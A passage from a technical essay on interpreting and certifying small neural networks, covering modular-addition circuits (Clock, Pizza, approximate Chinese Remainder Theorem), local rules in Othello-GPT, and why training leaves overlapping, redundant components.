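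On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% is little evidence for the Clock, because each formula explains much of the other's output. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that the Clock's waves explained 81% of their variance. The reverse comparison also gave 81%. This number follows from the Pizza formula's extra factor, whose average is about 0.637 and whose average square is 0.5, since 0.637² / 0.5 is 0.81. A certifier who reads that a formula explains 80% of the variance in a network's logits should therefore check how much the closest rival formula explains.

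### When one circle fails

Three of the circles in the fixed-attention network had k = 17, 3 and 44. For the example 40 + 14 = 54, the difference a − b is 26.

| Circle | Neighbours on the circle differ by | Factor when a − b = 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 17 | 7 | 0.03 |
| k = 3 | 20 | 0.53 |
| k = 44 | 4 | 0.34 |

On the first circle, 40 and 14 are almost exactly opposite, so it contributes next to nothing. The other two make up for it. If all three have equal weight, 54 scores 0.90 and the closest wrong answers, 15 and 34, score 0.82. For 27 + 27, which has the same answer, the scores are 3 and 1.94. The network should get both sums right, but its margin on 40 + 14 is about a fourteenth of its margin on 27 + 27, and a small error elsewhere could reverse the order. Of all possible differences, 26 gives these three circles the lowest total. (The trained network's weights were not equal,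 so these scores only illustrate the formula.)

Zhong and colleagues report that accuracy rose to 91.4% when they kept the six largest dimensions of the embedding, which they describe as three circles. Elsewhere they give 99.7% for the three main circles, and they don't explain the difference. The discrepancy matters to a certifier because 91.4% means about 300 wrong answers among the 3,481 pairs, while 99.7% means about 10.

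The network also had three circles that Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas, each with twice the frequency of one of the main circles. Doubling k = 17 gives 34, and on that circle numbers that differ by 26 are neighbours. The midpoint of two such numbers is almost on the rim and points directly away from the main circle's summed angle, so the network only has to reverse the midpoint's sign and does not need an absolute value. The accompanying circle favours the right answer most strongly where the main circle fails.

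Yet these circles hardly affect the finished network's accuracy. On their own they get 16.7% of pairs right, and removing them lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They matter more early in training. In a fixed-attention network after 600 passes through the training data, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles form to correct the main ones and that training later prunes them. A researcher describing the main mechanism can reasonably leave them out, but someone certifying that the network is right on every pair can't, because without them it gets about ten pairs wrong.

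### How many methods are there?

Zhong and colleagues trained many more networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. Strong attention usually led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. But after several tries they found a wide network with full attention that met their definition of the Pizza. A certifier therefore can't infer the method from the network's design.

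Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites this study as one of them. Part of the gap may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict definition, which counted a network as circular only if its four largest components were almost perfect waves and so excluded slightly distorted circles.

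In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that averaging produces. A true Clock would have put them on the rim. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The neurons of both designs responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

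This is strong evidence that the two designs start in the same way, but weaker evidence that they do the same thing overall. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the designs as very close under every metric, but in their own table they label the difference in gradient symmetry "very strong". They also found that some neurons in the ordinary transformer respond directly to the summed angle, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak form of multiplication. So "the Clock never occurs" may be right about the first layer's geometry, while the ordinary network still depends less on a − b than the fixed-attention one. A certifier needs to know about that dependence when looking for weak pairs.

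How a network receives its inputs also matters. Sager and colleagues' networks, from November 2026, take a and b side by side instead of adding their embeddings. All of them had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, which rules out the Pizza but doesn't establish the Clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similarly high scores in networks of this design whose first layer kept the two angles separate.

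### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A permutation is a way of rearranging a row of objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a further permutation. Permutations therefore form a group, as the numbers modulo p do under addition. A group is a set whose elements combine by an associative rule that can always be undone. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to combine them has 14,400 pairs to learn. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this task, training on 40% of the pairs and testing on the other 8,640, which are new combinations of permutations already seen in training.

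In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by how close the product is to the matrix for c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score for c is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), as in the Clock.

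In the main permutation network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One of them, the sign, assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The other represents each permutation as a 4 × 4 matrix. Keeping only the part of the logits that these two representations explained lowered the test loss by 70%. Other training runs learned different representations, and they varied in how many they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share an algorithm, but that studying one network does not tell you which version of it another has learned.

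In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on the same task and interpreted them differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the earlier study found circuits based on cosets, and they take this to refute the claim that networks multiply representation matrices. Multiplying a subgroup by each element of the group splits the group into blocks of equal size, called cosets. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that leave the last object in place form a subgroup whose cosets are five blocks of 24, one for each place where the last object can end up. A network could compute which block contains the answer, do the same for other subgroups, and pick the permutation that lies in all of those blocks.

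Some of the evidence fits both readings. A neuron that detects whether a permutation moves object i to place j is detecting a coset, but its pattern of activity is also, apart from a constant, a combination of entries of those 4 × 4 matrices. The sign representation likewise separates the even and odd permutations, which are two cosets. Finding only these two representations in the embeddings is therefore consistent with both matrix multiplication and coset detection. The two methods differ in how the neurons combine a and b, so only evidence about that step can distinguish them.

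### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues returned to modular addition and applied the coset reading there. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders for those numbers determine the answer. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so an answer modulo 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that lies in both.

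A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, which is a run of numbers that sit next to each other on one of the network's circles. For 40 + 14, the five numbers centred on the answer are:

- 40, 47, 54, 2 and 9 on the circle with k = 17;
- 14, 34, 54, 15 and 35 on the circle with k = 3;
- 46, 50, 54, 58 and 3 on the circle with k = 44.

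Only 54 is in all three lists. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. Each circle gives higher logits to the numbers in an approximate coset, and the summed logits are highest for the number that all the cosets share. McCracken and colleagues call this plan the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

They also estimated how many circles a network needs. Suppose it draws m frequencies at random for a modulus n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

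m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for n = 59, and nine for n = 5,900. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, O(log n). Logarithmic curves closely fitted the frequency counts that McCracken and colleagues found in trained networks, for both prime and composite moduli.

The theorem covers less than the plan does. Its logits are sums of cosines without the Pizza's extra factor, so its margin is the same for every pair with the same answer. With the three circles above, the margin for 40 + 14 would be 1.06, but the Pizza formula gives 0.07. The theorem also concerns frequencies drawn at random, whereas training selects them. The logarithmic count does not hold for every design. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies, of which there are 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding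 an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The account also assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency. McCracken and colleagues tested this by replacing neurons with fitted waves, and many networks across a wide range of training settings kept their accuracy. The fit was poorer in narrow networks, where some neurons mixed frequencies. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

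The task does not require smooth waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) has a similar result for cosine weights. A network's success is therefore no evidence that its neurons are smooth waves, and a certifier would have to check the neurons of each new network.

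### What the shared description leaves out

A shared description helps a certifier mainly by narrowing the search. An analyst can look for a few frequencies, measure the weight and phase of each, and calculate which pairs should have the smallest margins, instead of interpreting hundreds of neurons from scratch. A shared description can also help with a network that looks unfamiliar. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime, where the usual search for waves finds many frequencies. If the analyst writes each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base, multiplying becomes adding the exponents (2³ × 2² = 2⁵), and a Clock on the exponents accounts for the network with far fewer frequencies.

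But two networks can fit the same description and still behave differently in ways the description does not predict. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each to add modulo 31. Under ordinary training, the first layer relied on the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they adjusted training so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to about 254. Both versions used the same periodic computation, by all their checks. The version that used more neurons kept more of its accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but it averaged 97.6% on unseen pairs, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary version.

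The formula also left out much of what the networks computed. Its waves explained 57% of the variance in the ordinary network's logits and 42% in the other's. When Sager and colleagues fitted the waves to the training pairs and used them alone to answer the unseen pairs, every answer was right in every run of both versions. So the formula was more accurate than the networks it described, and the networks' errors came from the part of the logits it left out. Proving that the formula always gives the right answer would therefore not prove that the networks do. The network with 97.6% accuracy would still get about one unseen pair in forty wrong.

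## Telling an algorithm from a list of local rules

For modular addition, researchers could compare each network with a short exact formula. The board game Othello also has short exact rules, but the most detailed studies of a network trained on it describe something closer to a long list of local checks.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights that predicts a legal next move from the list of moves so far. Researchers trained it in 2022 on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but didn't learn strategy.

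The model computes the state of the board internally. A simple probe can read from its activations whether each square is empty, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probe with a predictor that used only who had played on each square and when, ignoring flips. That predictor got 81% of squares right and the probe got 98.6%, so the activations must also reflect the flips. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, erased the directions that such a probe reads, and a newly trained probe then did no better than chance.

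The board is an intermediate result that a certifier can check, so the model as a whole isn't a strictly unordered bag of heuristics. But each of the two steps, from moves to board and from board to legal moves, could still be a bag of heuristics.

### The rules researchers found

Four researchers concluded in an interim report of July 2024 that both steps probably consist of local rules, although they could not rule out that the model also contains a succinct algorithm. Their main example for the first step is a neuron in layer 1 (the layers run from 0 to 7) that follows the rule "if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs." This is a sensible guess, because a disc on A4 often traps discs along the fourth row. But the opponent may have played A4 to trap a column or diagonal instead, and B4 or C4 may still be "mine". The neuron activates anyway, and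 later layers correct the error.

For the second step, the team looked for neurons that detect board patterns, which are lines of discs that make a particular move legal. For a move on G1, one pattern is opposing discs on G2 and G3 with the player's own disc on G4. The team found 610 neurons whose activations each matched a group of patterns for a single move, with an F1 score above 0.99. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is present, and R is the share of those patterns' appearances that activate the neuron. Both P and R must be high for the score to exceed 0.99.

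Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of 1,036 patterns at this threshold. That probably understates the coverage. Counting the lines from all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036, but 76 of those lines start from the four central squares, where no one can move because they are full from the beginning of the game. Without those patterns, the coverage would be about 81%.

Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and changed that of other squares by only 0.03%. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so the neurons there normally suppress their moves. The team attributes this to training on random games, which rewards the model for giving every legal move the same probability and so sometimes for lowering one. The small effect in the earlier layers suggests that other parts of the model support the same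 move, as in the arithmetic circuits.

Singh and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, ran a more careful ablation test. They fitted decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activation. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. For each square, they zeroed the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern, and compared the effect in positions where that pattern made a move there legal with the effect in positions where a different pattern did.

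On the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted positions and 0.76% of the others. Because both groups involve the same move and the same removed neurons, the tenfold difference is good evidence that the labels are accurate. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the targeted positions, so the labelled neurons are only part of the mechanism.

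A bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), had less success with the flips. Maar assigned neurons to rules of the form "flip this many discs in this direction, up to this square", then, for each move, ablated every neuron except those whose rules applied. This reproduced the model's flips no better than ablating all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons were left intact.

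Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons follow interpretable rules, and notes that the experiment covered one narrow family of rules and might contain a bug. The test is also harsh because, if rules like the one for A4 often misfire, removing everything else also removes the corrections. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against clean rules that work alone than against a large set of unreliable ones.

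How readable the neurons are may also depend on the layer. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) describes a separate model, trained on a 6 × 6 board, whose MLP computations were split into features that are each active on few inputs. Decision trees matched 58.1% of features in the first layer with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% in the last. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found the most rule-like neurons of Othello-GPT in layers 5 and 6, near the output. The studies used different models, units and thresholds, so they don't contradict each other. Zhang's trees could also use only the board properties that Zhang had listed, a limit like the one on rule types in the arithmetic study.

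### Why local rules may still be an algorithm

Some algorithms look like a collection of local checks when a machine runs them in parallel. In binary addition, a carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. A standard fast adder tests all these possibilities at once, using 36 separate checks for eight-digit numbers, such as "column 2 has two 1s, and columns 3 and 4 each have at least one, so carry into column 5". An observer examining the parts one by one would see 36 unrelated rules, yet the circuit is correct for every pair of numbers.

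A legal Othello move needs an unbroken run of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the end, just as a carry needs an unbroken run of columns with a column of two 1s at the end. An engineer who had to check every move at once might well build detectors much like the 610 neurons, so finding those neurons is weak evidence against an algorithm. The A4 rule is better evidence because it is sometimes wrong, whereas every check in the adder is right. It isn't conclusive, though, because complicated parallel circuits can also compute values that later parts discard.

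A transformer's design also limits which methods it can use. A person keeps track of the board by updating it after every move. Each layer of a transformer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier moves. If layer 4 finishes computing the board for move 19, only layers 5 to 7 can use it for move 20, and each further move leaves fewer layers. An eight-layer transformer therefore can't track a 60-move game by updating the previous board after each move.

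Maar's work suggests that attention heads instead copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. For 82% of occupied squares, this description matched the colour that attention wrote. In every layer, the model's representation of the board was accurate up to some point in the game and then got worse, as expected if each layer can correct only a limited stretch of the game.

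This doesn't rule out a tidier method. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any process with finitely many states using far fewer layers than the process has steps. For example, if a light starts off, you can find out whether it is on after 60 presses of its switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. More generally, a network can combine the effects of steps 1 and 2, and of steps 3 and 4, then combine those results, and so on, which takes about six rounds for 60 steps.

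But the theorem's general construction needs a wider network as the number of states grows, and an Othello board has up to 3^64 arrangements, or about 3 × 10^30. So the theorem removes the objection about depth, but it doesn't supply a method that would fit in Othello-GPT. If no tidy method fits, the network's design would explain why it uses local rules, but a certifier would still have no short argument to check.

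The adder also makes it unclear what counts as one algorithm. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding numbers of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Computer scientists call the family uniform if a single program can write out every circuit in it. The circuits in a non-uniform family could have nothing in common, and such a family could even solve problems that no program can solve, because each circuit can have the right answers for its input size built in.

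By this standard, a list of rules can be an algorithm if a short instruction generates it. The 1,036 patterns qualify because they are all the combinations of a square, one of the eight directions, and a run of opposing discs that leaves room for the player's own disc. The same instruction gives 360 patterns on a 6 × 6 board. However, it generates the ideal list, and the network's list may differ.

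### The heuristics hypothesis

An online essay of October 2024 extended the idea to neural networks in general. Its "heuristics hypothesis" is that a network consists only of a bag of heuristics, and that people need nothing else to understand it. The essay defines a heuristic as a simple, local, interpretable function learned from the training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, researchers should try to explain single runs of a network through the heuristics active in them, which would not require cataloguing everything the network has learned.

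One critic replied that the hypothesis predicts nothing, because anyone can break any computation into simple functions if there is no limit on how many. The essay's author conceded this, but maintained that the claim about human understanding is testable. The critic answered that a computer is not easy to understand even though its individual logic gates are. The author thought people would rarely need to consider so many heuristics at once, and expected automated tools to help.

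The critic is right about the hypothesis as stated, and suggested repairing it with limits such as "each heuristic depends on fewer than five others below it". Such limits would make the hypothesis easier to refute, but the author preferred to wait for more experiments. The Othello studies are more useful because their claims are specific. They specify a neuron, the patterns it should respond to and the move that the model should predict less well without it, and Maar's version failed its test.

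### Four criteria, applied to Othello-GPT

Description length is the most direct criterion. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, argues that an algorithm should be a succinct description of the programs that implement it. A program P has a succinct algorithm A if size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), for a chosen function f that grows more slowly than its input. Seiller shows that the share of programs with such a description tends to zero as program size increases, and infers that we shouldn't expect one for a network with generic weights. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and because the criterion only restricts how f grows, it can't classify a single network of fixed size.

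The practical test is how much one must add to the short description to make it fit the network. For Othello-GPT, the additions include which patterns each neuron groups together, the patterns with no close match, the suppressing neurons in layer 7, and other neurons that respond mainly to the move number. No one has shown that this list is short. A coarser description fits much better. "Work out the board, then find the legal moves" is a good account of Othello-GPT even if each step is a collection of local rules. Seiller points out that one program can implement several algorithms at different levels of detail.

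We can tell a general procedure from a finite list by how it behaves on larger inputs. A 16 × 16 board would have 10,780 patterns, about ten times as many as the 8 × 8 board, but the instruction that generates them would stay the same. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) contains the similar idea that if an agent has internalised a general algorithm, we should expect it to succeed on a new version of the task. We can't run this test on Othello-GPT because it has no tokens for a larger board.

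Longer games are the nearest substitute. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The rise is consistent with a method that needs more layers than the model has, but crowded boards late in the game may also be harder for other reasons, so the evidence is only suggestive. The model's top choice is illegal far less often, so a certifier must specify whether the user takes the top choice or samples.

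The evidence on whether the model shares parts across positions is mixed. A programmer would write one test for trapped discs and apply it to every square. A transformer has no built-in way to share a test across squares, so even a tidy solution might need a copy for each one. It is therefore more useful to check whether the copies match. In the interim report, the A4 rule did not carry over to other parts of the board, though one rule is a small sample.

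The model stores the board more uniformly. A probe normally uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built an equally accurate probe with 58% of the parameters, using shared vectors for squares and colours. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board.

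In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two versions of Othello with different rules. Directions found with one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. Both results concern how networks store the board, and Lee and colleagues say they did not study how the model computes it. Othello-GPT may well use many unshared rules to compute a board that it stores in a shared format.

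A certifier can learn more from the pattern of a network's errors than from the error rate, because a low rate could come from either a slightly noisy algorithm or a bag of rules. The interim report cites an error rate of 0.01% as a sign of heuristics, since a short program for Othello would make no mistakes. Maar measured 0.007%, and Garg found 34 illegal predictions in 58,992 positions, or 0.06%. But the networks that learned modular addition also made mistakes, even where an exact formula described their main computation.

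Garg's error rate after a pass was 1.33%, more than 20 times the overall rate. The input doesn't mark passes, so the model has to infer them from the board. Maar reports that most attention heads concentrate on moves either an even or an odd number of steps back, which separates the two players' moves correctly until someone passes. A rule that players always alternate would explain why errors cluster after passes. A correct program would instead check whether the next player can move.

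No one has yet tested that explanation. One test would be to count how many of the illegal moves predicted after a pass would have been legal for the other player. Cao and colleagues already record this type of violation separately.

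## Why training leaves overlapping parts

The networks described so far use many parts that do similar work, although short exact procedures exist for addition and for Othello. One cause is that gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and an extra rule usually lowers it even when the answer is already right. The usual loss is −ln(P), where P is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If there are only two candidate answers and the right one scores m points higher, the loss is ln(1 + e^−m). Three rules that each add one point to this lead give a loss of 0.049, and a fourth lowers it to 0.018 without changing the answer. The loss includes no penalty for the number of rules, so adding the fourth creates no pressure to remove the first three.

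Nikankin and colleagues studied how the heuristics developed in Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published copies saved during training. They examined a copy every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the final one at step 143,000. The neurons that follow rules in the finished model acquired them gradually. At each stage, the heuristics shared with the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed to performance. The knockout experiment also ruined accuracy at every stage, so the team found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced.

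This is consistent with training keeping early rules and adding new ones. But the remaining 21% came from heuristics that later lost their role, so training also discards some rules. The analysis also can't show what happened before step 23,000. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies learned early, and say it is unclear whether regularisation (an added penalty, such as one on large weights) would help.

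### Neurons that cancel each other's errors

Overlapping parts can also correct one another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how this happens in networks with one hidden layer. They trained 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron's weights came to follow a wave with a single frequency k, shifted by an angle φ called its phase. If the neurons square their inputs, which makes the mathematics easier, one neuron's contribution to the logit of candidate c is proportional to

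cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) × [cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + 2cos(w_k c + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where w_k = 2πk/p, as before. The first term in the square brackets is highest at the right answer. The other two are noise, and they depend on φ. Three neurons with the same frequency and phases of 0°, 60° and 120° produce noise that cancels exactly, while their first terms add up. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

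Suppose every frequency has N neurons with balanced phases and the same strength s. Adding up all their contributions gives

logit(c) = (sN/2) × (−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b])

Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5 in units of sN/2. The numbers 10 and 18, which are twice 5 and twice 9, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. These two false peaks come from the factor in a − b, the same weakness as in the Pizza. But the right answer's lead is the same for every pair of different numbers, and larger when the two numbers are equal, so no pair produces a near tie like the one for 40 + 14 with three circles.

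The formula is a short argument that a large collection of overlapping neurons gets every input right. Overlap therefore doesn't rule out a certificate if the parts overlap in a regular way. But trained networks meet the formula's assumptions only approximately. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU neurons, and it still got every pair right when they replaced ReLU with squaring after training. With cubing, accuracy fell to 3.6%, about the level of guessing. These results are good evidence that the formula describes the main computation, but a certifier would still have to bound the effect of uneven phases and strengths.

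He and colleagues also built networks by hand, each with 128 neurons, and varied the number of frequencies the neurons used. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, averaged 0.029 with four, and was 7.4 × 10^−15 with all eleven. Because the number of neurons stayed the same, the improvement came from the variety of frequencies.

Their analysis of training explains why so many neurons end up with the same frequency. While the weights are small, each neuron's gradient depends almost entirely on its own weights. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency with the largest and best-aligned starting weights outgrows the rest. This happens separately in each neuron, and there are 512 neurons but only 11 frequencies, so many neurons end up with the same one. The analysis covers the early part of training from small weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes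 a related network in which whole frequencies appear one after another, each in its own stage of training, so training also adds new features to those already present in that network.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied which solutions have the largest margin once training has finished. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, on the input pair where that lead is smallest, with the total size of the weights held fixed. They proved that if a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their inputs (88 when the modulus p is 23), then in every solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears somewhere in the network. Weights without clean frequencies can also give all the right answers, but with a smaller margin.

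By this measure, the best network has a great deal of overlap. But the theorem assumes an unusual way of measuring the size of the weights, and it describes the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not reach. It also doesn't describe the transformers that learned only a handful of frequencies. He et al. connect the theorem to ordinary training by showing that, while the weights are small, lowering the usual loss is nearly the same as raising the right answer's average lead over all the candidates. Certification depends on the smallest lead, which can be small even when the average is large.

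### Many weight settings for one function

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. Only the sum of their output weights affects the network's output, so weights of 4 and 0, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2 all give the same function and the same loss. Both weights also receive the same gradient, so plain gradient descent preserves the initial difference between them. It never shifts the combined weight onto one neuron and leaves the other unused.

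*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses "degeneracy" for this freedom to change the weights without changing the function, which is different from the word's biological sense. The paper identifies three sources of this freedom inside a network. Activations can be combinations of each other, as in the example. The gradients that reach a layer can depend on each other in the same way, and ReLU neurons can be active on exactly the same inputs.

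They measure it with a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The local learning coefficient is

λ = lim (ε → 0) ε × d/dε log V(ε)

which measures how quickly that volume shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If the loss in the example is (w₁ + w₂ − 4)², the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. The effective number of parameters is 2λ, which here is 1, although the network has two weights.

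The theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low λ because they take up more of the space of possible weights. This would make leftover freedom normal in trained networks. But the theory describes an idealised learner that evaluates every setting of the weights on unlimited data, and Bushnaq and colleagues had to adapt it for real networks. One problem is that two networks can have the same average loss and still compute different functions, so the researchers propose comparing the networks' outputs on each input, which a certifier would also want to do.

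A network might have a much shorter description than its number of weights suggests. That description is harder to find when weights can be changed without harm only on some inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that searches for directions in the weights that a researcher can remove on certain inputs without harm. Such a direction may look useless in a narrow test but be essential on other inputs.

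### When training cleans up

Training sometimes replaces old methods, as in grokking, where a network switches from memorised answers to a general method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example added to the training set, but a general method doesn't. Above some critical amount of data, the general method is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight to it from the memorising circuit. The switch comes late because the general method is slower to learn.

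Varma and colleagues tested this explanation's unusual predictions on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113. They took networks that had learned the general method and trained them further on a small subset of the same pairs. As they had predicted, when the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, regardless of the strength of the weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on amounts of data near the critical size. At least six ended with partial accuracy on new pairs, in one case 83%, apparently because both memorising and general circuits remained.

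Cleanup can therefore stop partway. In a simplified model, Varma and colleagues found that the less efficient circuit disappears under some conditions and keeps a small weight under others, even at the lowest possible loss. They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, since networks can grok without weight decay. The explanation also relies on a general method being much more efficient than a lookup table. A language model's arithmetic heuristics probably fall between the two in efficiency, because each applies to many sums, so weight decay may do little to remove them.

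Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, does not necessarily reduce duplication either. A ReLU neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2 multiplies a positive input by 4. Two neurons whose weights are all √2 multiply it by 2 each, for the same total of 4. The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

He and colleagues saw a different kind of cleaning when they trained a network to add modulo 23 on 75% of the pairs. After memorisation, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron until one remained. This simplifies individual neurons, but it doesn't merge neurons that have the same frequency. The network also reached about 70% accuracy on the test pairs while it was still memorising, because many of those pairs were training pairs in reverse order. Testers measuring generalisation should hold out a + b and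 b + a together.

The general method can also be present before it works. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* examines networks of 256 neurons that learned to add modulo 97 from data in which up to 30% of the answers were wrong. With 30% wrong, accuracy on new pairs of numbers was 0.40%, worse than guessing. Replacing each neuron's weights with ideal waves, using the main frequency and phases read from that neuron, raised accuracy to 95.8%. The same replacement also gave substantial accuracy in networks that had only just memorised their training data. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens a method that is already there.

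However, the replacement also used knowledge of what a good solution looks like to give every neuron the same strength and a perfectly clean wave. The original network still got almost everything wrong.

### Training for fewer parts

If training determines how much overlap remains, a developer might be able to choose a method that leaves less to certify. Sager and colleagues, whose adjusted training spread modular addition over more neurons, also explained why ordinary training concentrates it in fewer. They trained their ordinary networks with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradient, and added weight decay to the gradient before this scaling. When a neuron's gradient is weak, decay makes up most of the update, and the neuron's weights shrink. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer ended up nearly unused. Almost all of them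 were in use when the network first fitted its training pairs, so in this case the shift to a general method reduced the number of neurons in use.

The difference was larger in networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. Sager and colleagues removed neurons one at a time while accuracy stayed above 95%. Ordinary training left 33 to 98 neurons, compared with 138 to 229 when every neuron received an equally strong learning signal. Another variant, which gave each neuron an adjustable multiplier and applied decay to that multiplier, left only 14 to 22, which would be much easier for an analyst to inspect.

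It is less clear that this would help with language models. In one with 30 million weights, Adam with the same form of weight decay left 24% of the MLP neurons nearly unused. Balancing the decay across neurons reduced that to 1.3% and improved the model's predictions. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models that applies decay separately from the gradient, left 0.9% nearly unused. Standard training may therefore keep nearly every neuron in use, and concentrating the work in fewer neurons may make the model worse. Even a smaller set of working neurons could contain many overlapping rules.

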